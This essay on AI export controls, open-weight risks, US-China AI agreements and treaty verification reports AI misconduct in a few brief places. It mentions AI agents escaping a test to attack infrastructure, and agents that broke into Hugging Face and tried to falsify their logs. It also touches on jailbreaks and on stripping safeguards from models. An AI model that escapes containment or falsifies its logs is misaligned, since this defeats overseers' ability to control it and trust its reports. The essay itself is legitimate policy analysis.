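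American law no longer has an export control specifically for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 introduced one for closed models (Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025)). It covered models that took at least 10^26 operations to train. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally removed it in November 2026. A fixed threshold would have become outdated quickly, since on the estimates above, within a year a model with the same abilities might take fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

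### Models that nobody can recall

If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody needs to steal them, and neither the developer nor a government can get them back. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, as researchers did in 2023 to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a dangerous capability could be available to everyone soon after a leading company first produces it. This is the most serious gap in any plan to keep AI from rogue actors. Chip controls barely help, because a small group can rent the chips it needs to run a published model.

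Supporters of open release reply that defenders get the model too. Small companies and poor countries can use it to find flaws in their software without asking an American company for permission. This is a good argument for cyber defence, at least where people can install the fixes, but it is much weaker in biology, where a published model could help an attacker immediately while vaccines still need trials.

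A developer could publish a model without its dangerous capabilities by removing hazardous material from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out dangerous biology and found that the model resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing knowledge. But the model could still use such information when someone included it in the prompt. Filtering may also be less effective in a model capable enough to infer what its developers removed.

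### Who may use the strongest models

A developer that keeps its weights private can decide who uses the model and for what. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to about 200 organisations and gave the public Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). The safeguards block dangerous requests and should stop many novices, but a persistent user may find a "jailbreak", a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards.

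In June 2026, the US government feared a jailbreak and used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. This was the first known use of export controls against a specific leading model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

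Anthropic objected that the government had shown it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. A Pentagon official replied that some things mattered more than revenue (LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*). The suspension was brief, but it showed that a government can cut off a hosted model within hours, which it could never do with published weights. It also showed that nationality is a crude test, since the order shut out foreign defenders along with any attackers. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users by nationality, an American terrorist would have kept access.

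Rivals with access to a model can also copy it by distillation, which means training their own system on its answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and no court has tested the claims.

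If the exchanges averaged 1,000 words, they would total 16 billion words, whereas developers train large models on trillions. Copying on that scale could improve an existing model but could hardly replace the computing power used to produce it. Developers can close suspicious accounts, but middlemen can open new ones. A company could stop distillation almost completely by keeping its best model to itself, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one.

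### Have the controls held China back?

Critics say the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, long argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China would benefit their Chinese competitors. In January Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, defended H200 sales as a way to strengthen the "American technology ecosystem" (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)).

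The objection is partly right, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia turn to Chinese chipmakers, and their orders help pay for those chipmakers' research. But Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a goal in 2015, seven years before the main American controls, and in 2026 it kept out hundreds of thousands of American chips that Washington was willing to let China buy. Relaxing the controls didn't end Beijing's effort to replace American chips, and relaxing them further probably wouldn't either.

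There is reasonable evidence that the controls hurt Chinese AI companies. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year, a third of the number of H200s later stuck in Hong Kong. Kessler had an interest in giving a low figure, and output has probably grown since.

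The effect on Chinese models is harder to establish. The United States has far more computing power, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. Perhaps distillation and rented chips have made up much of the difference, in which case the November rule should widen the gap. Or perhaps following a leader takes much less computing power than leading, and the rule will change little. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, but the gap over the next year or two will be a useful test of these two explanations.

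How much a delay is worth depends on when superintelligence arrives. If it arrives within five years, a shortage of chips now could matter more than the stronger Chinese industry that results later. If it takes twenty, the controls might mainly help create a competitor that no longer needs American suppliers.

### Denial as a sign of hostility

Denying a rival chips can also look like a bid for dominance, and the wording of American documents makes it easy to see it that way. The January rule, which relaxed the controls, refers to "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. If Beijing believes that an American superintelligence would be decisive, each new control gives it more reason to think that waiting will only worsen its position.

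American officials can reply that a state has no duty to sell its rival equipment with military uses. Refusing to sell chips is also much milder than sabotaging a data centre, and it doesn't affect China's nuclear deterrent. These are fairly good answers to the charge of aggression, but the controls are no less alarming to a government that expects to fall behind.

Controls aimed only at rogue actors would be easier to defend. China has as much to lose from an engineered epidemic as the United States, and Hendrycks and colleagues think all nations share an interest in keeping dangerous capabilities from terrorists. Washington could present location checks on chips or stronger security for model weights as protection for both countries if it didn't also use these measures to preserve its lead.

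Denying China chips and getting its cooperation conflict most over open-weight models, because Chinese companies publish many of the best ones. The United States can make it harder for those companies to train new models, but only the Chinese government can stop them from publishing the models they already have. It has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to cut off its supply of chips.

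## Agreements between rival states

Short of sabotage, neither Washington nor Beijing can stop the other's companies from building dangerous AI unless the other government agrees. Proposals for an agreement between them range from a hotline to a worldwide halt. Each would affect a different link in the argument that an AI lead makes catastrophe possible:

| Agreement | What each government gives up | Link it could break |
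|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Silence about its own accidents | None, though it makes a war by mistake less likely |
| Shared testing practice | Some knowledge of how it tests models | The rival's inability to defend itself, slightly, because both learn what to defend against |
| Bans on particular uses | Some options in a war | The use of the weapons, if leaders keep their word |
| Verified limits on training | The largest new models | The size of the lead |
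| International inspectorate | Secrecy about data centres | The secrecy in which a lead could grow |
| Joint international project | National control of the strongest AI | The lead itself, because no state has one |
| Moratorium | Further progress towards superintelligence | The new weapons, because nobody builds the AI that would design them |

The least demanding agreements barely weaken the argument, and those that would refute it require governments to open up, or hand over, the technology they compete over most.

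### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The United States and China held formal AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Seth Center, who led the American side, says in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that China "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Six months later in Peru, Presidents Biden and Xi still agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview alarmed both governments.

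At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

The channel could matter if, for example, an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers, and a quick call might persuade them that it was an accident. But a government that had attacked on purpose would also claim it was an accident, so the caller would need evidence. The agents' logs might not be enough, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify theirs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident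 channel*.

Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify a call. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold and assign technical staff to the job.

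Shared testing is less advanced. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has an agency with clear authority to evaluate the most advanced models. The American process is voluntary and incomplete, and at least eight Chinese bodies have a stake in evaluation. The Asia Society expects the talks to take at least one to two years and doesn't expect them to produce a single arms-control treaty.

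Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These phrases leave it unclear whether the commitment covers every military decision or only major ones. VOA reports that the commitment appears in no written statement from the talks, so there is no text to settle the question.

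Bessent also did not explain what counts as involvement. Even a commander who spends ten seconds approving a machine's list of targets is involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. In the case of the Chinese ship earlier in the year, a chatbot's mistake nearly led to a boarding even though people were involved throughout.

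A promise to involve humans also does nothing to restrain a leader who wants to attack. A ban on hacking each other's nuclear command systems would restrain such a leader more, because it would protect the other side's ability to retaliate. But neither side could be sure that the other was complying.

*Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes these steps as confidence-building measures because they have no verification or enforcement. More such measures may follow, as Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan on strategic stability (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

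### What China says it wants

Xi publicly asks for more cooperation than Trump does. In July he called for shared rules and technical standards for AI. In Shenzhen he urged the two countries to coordinate against security risks and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump said at the same gathering that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi's public remarks don't support the claim that China agreed, but the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

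The United States and China each suspect that the other's proposals are a trap. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials assume this of any American plan to limit a capability. On the American side, Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, argue that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They say that courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme also supports their suspicion, but the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention knowing that nobody would inspect its compliance. Their argument is therefore strongest against agreements without inspections.

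Seth Center says that since Geneva, more Chinese researchers have come to take the risks seriously and China's leaders have begun to speak more openly about safety, perhaps because the country's strong models have given them confidence. But he warns that Beijing may also see American anxiety as a chance to sell its models around the world while the United States hesitates.

China refuses to join talks on nuclear limits with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are much larger, according to The Star's *US unlikely to convince China to join new nuclear arms control agreement* (2026). For the same reason, it might reject an AI agreement that locked in its disadvantage. A common ceiling on training would stop American models from pulling further ahead, but it would leave the United States with roughly 16 times as much computing power as China for running models.

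### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) set out a draft worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI that borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In a later and much more detailed plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed that the United States and China lead an Executive Council that could admit other members. The two countries would then persuade or pressure others to sign. An agreement between these two alone would not be enough, because Scher and colleagues expect the next competitor to catch up within a couple of years.

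The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The ban's threshold is low enough to prohibit training another model on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them at a monitored site. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 and about five years to reach 10^24.

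That arithmetic holds only if training methods don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could match the result of today's 10^24-operation run in about 67 days. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. The draft would therefore also ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide, while allowing work on specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the banned research, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers.

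This is the most intrusive part of the plan, because a government that tracks scientists and watches every large computer could abuse that power. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, since between one and ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. That is a good reply if superintelligence is close, but if it is fifty years away, people would live under surveillance and lose the benefits of better AI while getting very little in return.

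The halt could last for decades. It would end once researchers had a track record of several years in solving alignment problems (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) and governments had controls on misuse.

The draft agreement would allow existing models to stay in use, which made more sense when it appeared in November 2025. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to act before anyone trains an AI that can do catastrophic harm simply by running, because after that they would have to control the use of AI as well as its training. OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra suggests that an AI capable of catastrophic cyberattacks may already exist. A moratorium signed now could still prevent a superintelligence from designing new weapons, but people could continue to use Astra to find flaws in a power company's network.

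### How inspectors would check

An inspectorate could enforce such a moratorium or supervise continued development. Many proposals model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The forum essay *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* describes a version by the researcher Haydn Belfield in which only countries that accept oversight can buy the best chips. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made a similar bargain by offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. Access to the best chips would attract countries with no chip industry, but it would appeal less to China as Chinese chip factories improve.

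Verification could work like this:

1. Each state declares its AI chips, data centres and chip factories. Inspectors compare the totals with production records, sales invoices and the findings of intelligence agencies.
2. The state moves its chips to monitored sites, where inspectors count and tag them. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, because remote checks are not yet reliable.
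3. Inspectors measure each site's electricity use and the data moving between its chips. Electricity use shows roughly how many chips are running. Data traffic helps to show what they are doing, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, while answering a question takes only a few.
4. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, along with the data and instructions they used. Inspectors choose some stretches at random, repeat them, and check that they get the same result. Yonadav Shavit proposed a system of this kind in 2023.
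5. Inspectors visit suspicious sites at short notice, interview researchers and follow up reports from whistleblowers, since a cheat will leave the important things out of its declaration.

Random checks of training records can require little computing. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 segments and falsifies the records for 5 percent of them. If inspectors rerun 60 segments chosen at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, using less than 1 percent of the original computing. If the developer falsified only 1 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent.

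The inspectors must also be unable to steal the model. They could repeat the calculations on an on-site computer with no outside connection, and leave with only a pass or fail result. Each time the developer saves a copy of the model, it could give the inspectors a digital fingerprint of that copy. They could use the fingerprint later to check whether anyone had altered the copy, without seeing its contents.

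The United States and the Soviet Union solved a similar problem under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, which carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors used a neutron detector to tell them apart. American inspectors also lived beside a Soviet missile factory to check what left it. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Inspections stopped in 2001, and the treaty ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

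This is an encouraging precedent, because the Soviet Union destroyed its missiles even though it had no independent courts to enforce the treaty. Fujimoto and Benz object that AI has no equivalent of the neutron detector. Experts on both sides could accept a physical measurement, but no test can show conclusively that a model is safe. Fujimoto and Benz are right about models, but a limit on training is easier to check, because inspectors only need to count chips and operations and don't have to agree on what the finished model might do.

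### What a cheat could hide

Chips bought before the agreement would be the easiest to hide. If a country has a million chips and inspectors can estimate the total only to within 5 percent, 50,000 could be missing without the inspectors being able to prove it. Those 50,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. Scher and colleagues therefore insist on finding old chips as well as tracking new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the total.

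The table assumes that each hidden chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling:

| Hidden chips | Power needed | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | about 5 years | about 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | about 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

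A site using 140 megawatts needs as much electricity as a small city and would be hard to hide. One using 14 megawatts could pass for a factory. If inspectors and spies had a 10 percent chance of finding that smaller site each month, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding it before it finished a training run of 10^26 operations. If other governments needed three months to respond, the chance of finding the site early enough would fall to about 50 percent. Raising the monthly chance of finding it to 30 percent would increase that to about 90 percent.

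These times are rough estimates because nobody knows how many operations a superintelligence would need. A party that cheats could also improve an existing model with little extra training, for example by giving it more time to reason. *AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* estimates that such methods make the same chips about three times as effective each year. Inspectors who count chips would not detect this work, which could take place in an ordinary office.

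### Leaving the agreement openly

Openly breaking the agreement would be quicker. The draft treaty leaves chips in place so that people can keep using AI. A government that expelled inspectors from sites holding a million chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in three days, or one ten times larger in a month. It would probably need many experiments to reach superintelligence, but its rivals might have only weeks or months to respond. By comparison, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb.

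Dismantling the world's AI chips and their supply chain could lengthen this breakout time to a decade or more, but Scher and colleagues decided against it because people would lose the AI they already use. They rely instead on sanctions and, if those fail, on whatever means countries have to disrupt the project, which brings back all the risks of sabotage.

Detecting a violation doesn't guarantee a response either. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's declaration of its plutonium didn't match their samples. North Korea expelled inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the next month, and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had almost four years to stop it and failed, partly because North Korean artillery could bombard Seoul. They would have far less time to stop an AI breakout, and if the United States or China were breaking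 out, they would be confronting a major nuclear power.

### Off-switches in many hands

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes to give many governments the means to stop a breakout. To keep any state from gaining a lead it could exploit, a new international organisation would gather most of the world's best chips in a few guarded sites and develop AI there for all its members. It would be structured like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put two industries essential for war under a common authority soon after the Second World War. Members would share the technology the AI produced, and quotas would divide access to computing power partly by population and need.

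The organisation would then be dangerous, because whoever captured it would control most of the world's AI. The essay therefore proposes giving member states remote off-switches that work if about 30 percent of them agree. In an organisation of 20 members, any six could shut down a site, so a government that wanted to protect a dangerous project would have to keep 15 members from voting against it. A minority could also force a pause in development. As a last resort, any state with missiles could destroy a site, so the organisation would build its sites far from cities. The essay presents these measures as an extension of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, with the threat shared among many states.

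The low threshold would let six governments shut down a harmless project to win a trade concession. A hacker who gained control of the switches might disable much of the world's AI at once.

Setting up the organisation would be harder still. The United States would have to hand over more computing power than any other member, and let countries with no advanced AI turn it off. The essay suggests that France, Britain and the European Union form an early coalition and announce what might make them intervene, in deliberately vague terms. But they depend on American troops for defence, so Washington might not take the threat seriously. The essay also warns that if the United States refused to cooperate, a frightened Russia might attack American AI sites with conventional missiles, and then with nuclear ones. That danger gives Washington a reason to negotiate, but could just as easily persuade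 it to defend its sites.

### Whether the leader would agree

A country that expects to win the AI race has less reason to stop than one that expects to lose. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium. Before the September summit, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, urged the two governments to discuss their shared worry about losing control of AI.

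A simple example shows how strong that worry has to be. Suppose each government values a moratorium at 50, winning the race at 100, losing it at 0, and anyone losing control of the AI at −100. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning when the AI stays under control, it prefers the moratorium only if it thinks the chance of losing control is above about 17 percent. A follower with a 20 percent chance of winning prefers the moratorium even if it thinks there is no chance of losing control.

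If loss of control is ten times as bad, at −1,000, the leader's threshold falls to about 3 percent. Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, which would be enough to persuade the leader to sign at this value but not at the original one. Poor verification raises the threshold. With the original values, if the leader also sees a 20 percent chance that its rival will cheat undetected and win, the threshold rises from 17 to 22 percent. Better inspection would therefore make the leader more willing to sign and cheating harder.

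American views of the danger vary. Bessent says the United States can't pause because China won't. Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who now leads AI at Meta, wrote in an essay on 22 November that it is "hard to imagine" humans keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. VOA reported that Representative Yassamin Ansari shared the essay and called on Congress to ban superintelligence.

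Even if a president wanted a treaty, it would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the security company Gladstone AI, interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and concluded that the present course won't produce a US-China treaty. Jeremie Harris told Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that the need for ratification makes a treaty "a non-starter". The Senate has approved strong agreements before, including the 1987 missile treaty by 93 votes to 5. A president can also make a deal without the Senate, but the next president can easily abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran agreement in 2018.

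R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that the United States should talk to China but make no binding commitments, because any formal limit might hold back Americans while China ignored it. It points out that the Cold War hotline was valuable for communication in a crisis, not for producing treaties. This is a sound defence of the incident channel, but a hotline can't stop either country from building an AI that the other fears.

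The Harris brothers still expect a deal, but only after a disaster. Jeremie Harris imagines an AI incident that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and kills two million, a far higher death rate than any real blackout has caused. In his scenario, Trump then goes to Xi and demands that China stop. Harris says the United States doesn't yet have the technology to check whether China had complied. The brothers want the United States to prepare enforcement tools now.

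Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* also predicts that shocks will lead to agreements, and cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which helped bring about the Partial Test Ban Treaty a year later. That treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from a distance. It left out underground tests because the two governments couldn't agree on inspections. A hasty AI agreement might similarly cover large data centres and leave out research, which is much harder to inspect.
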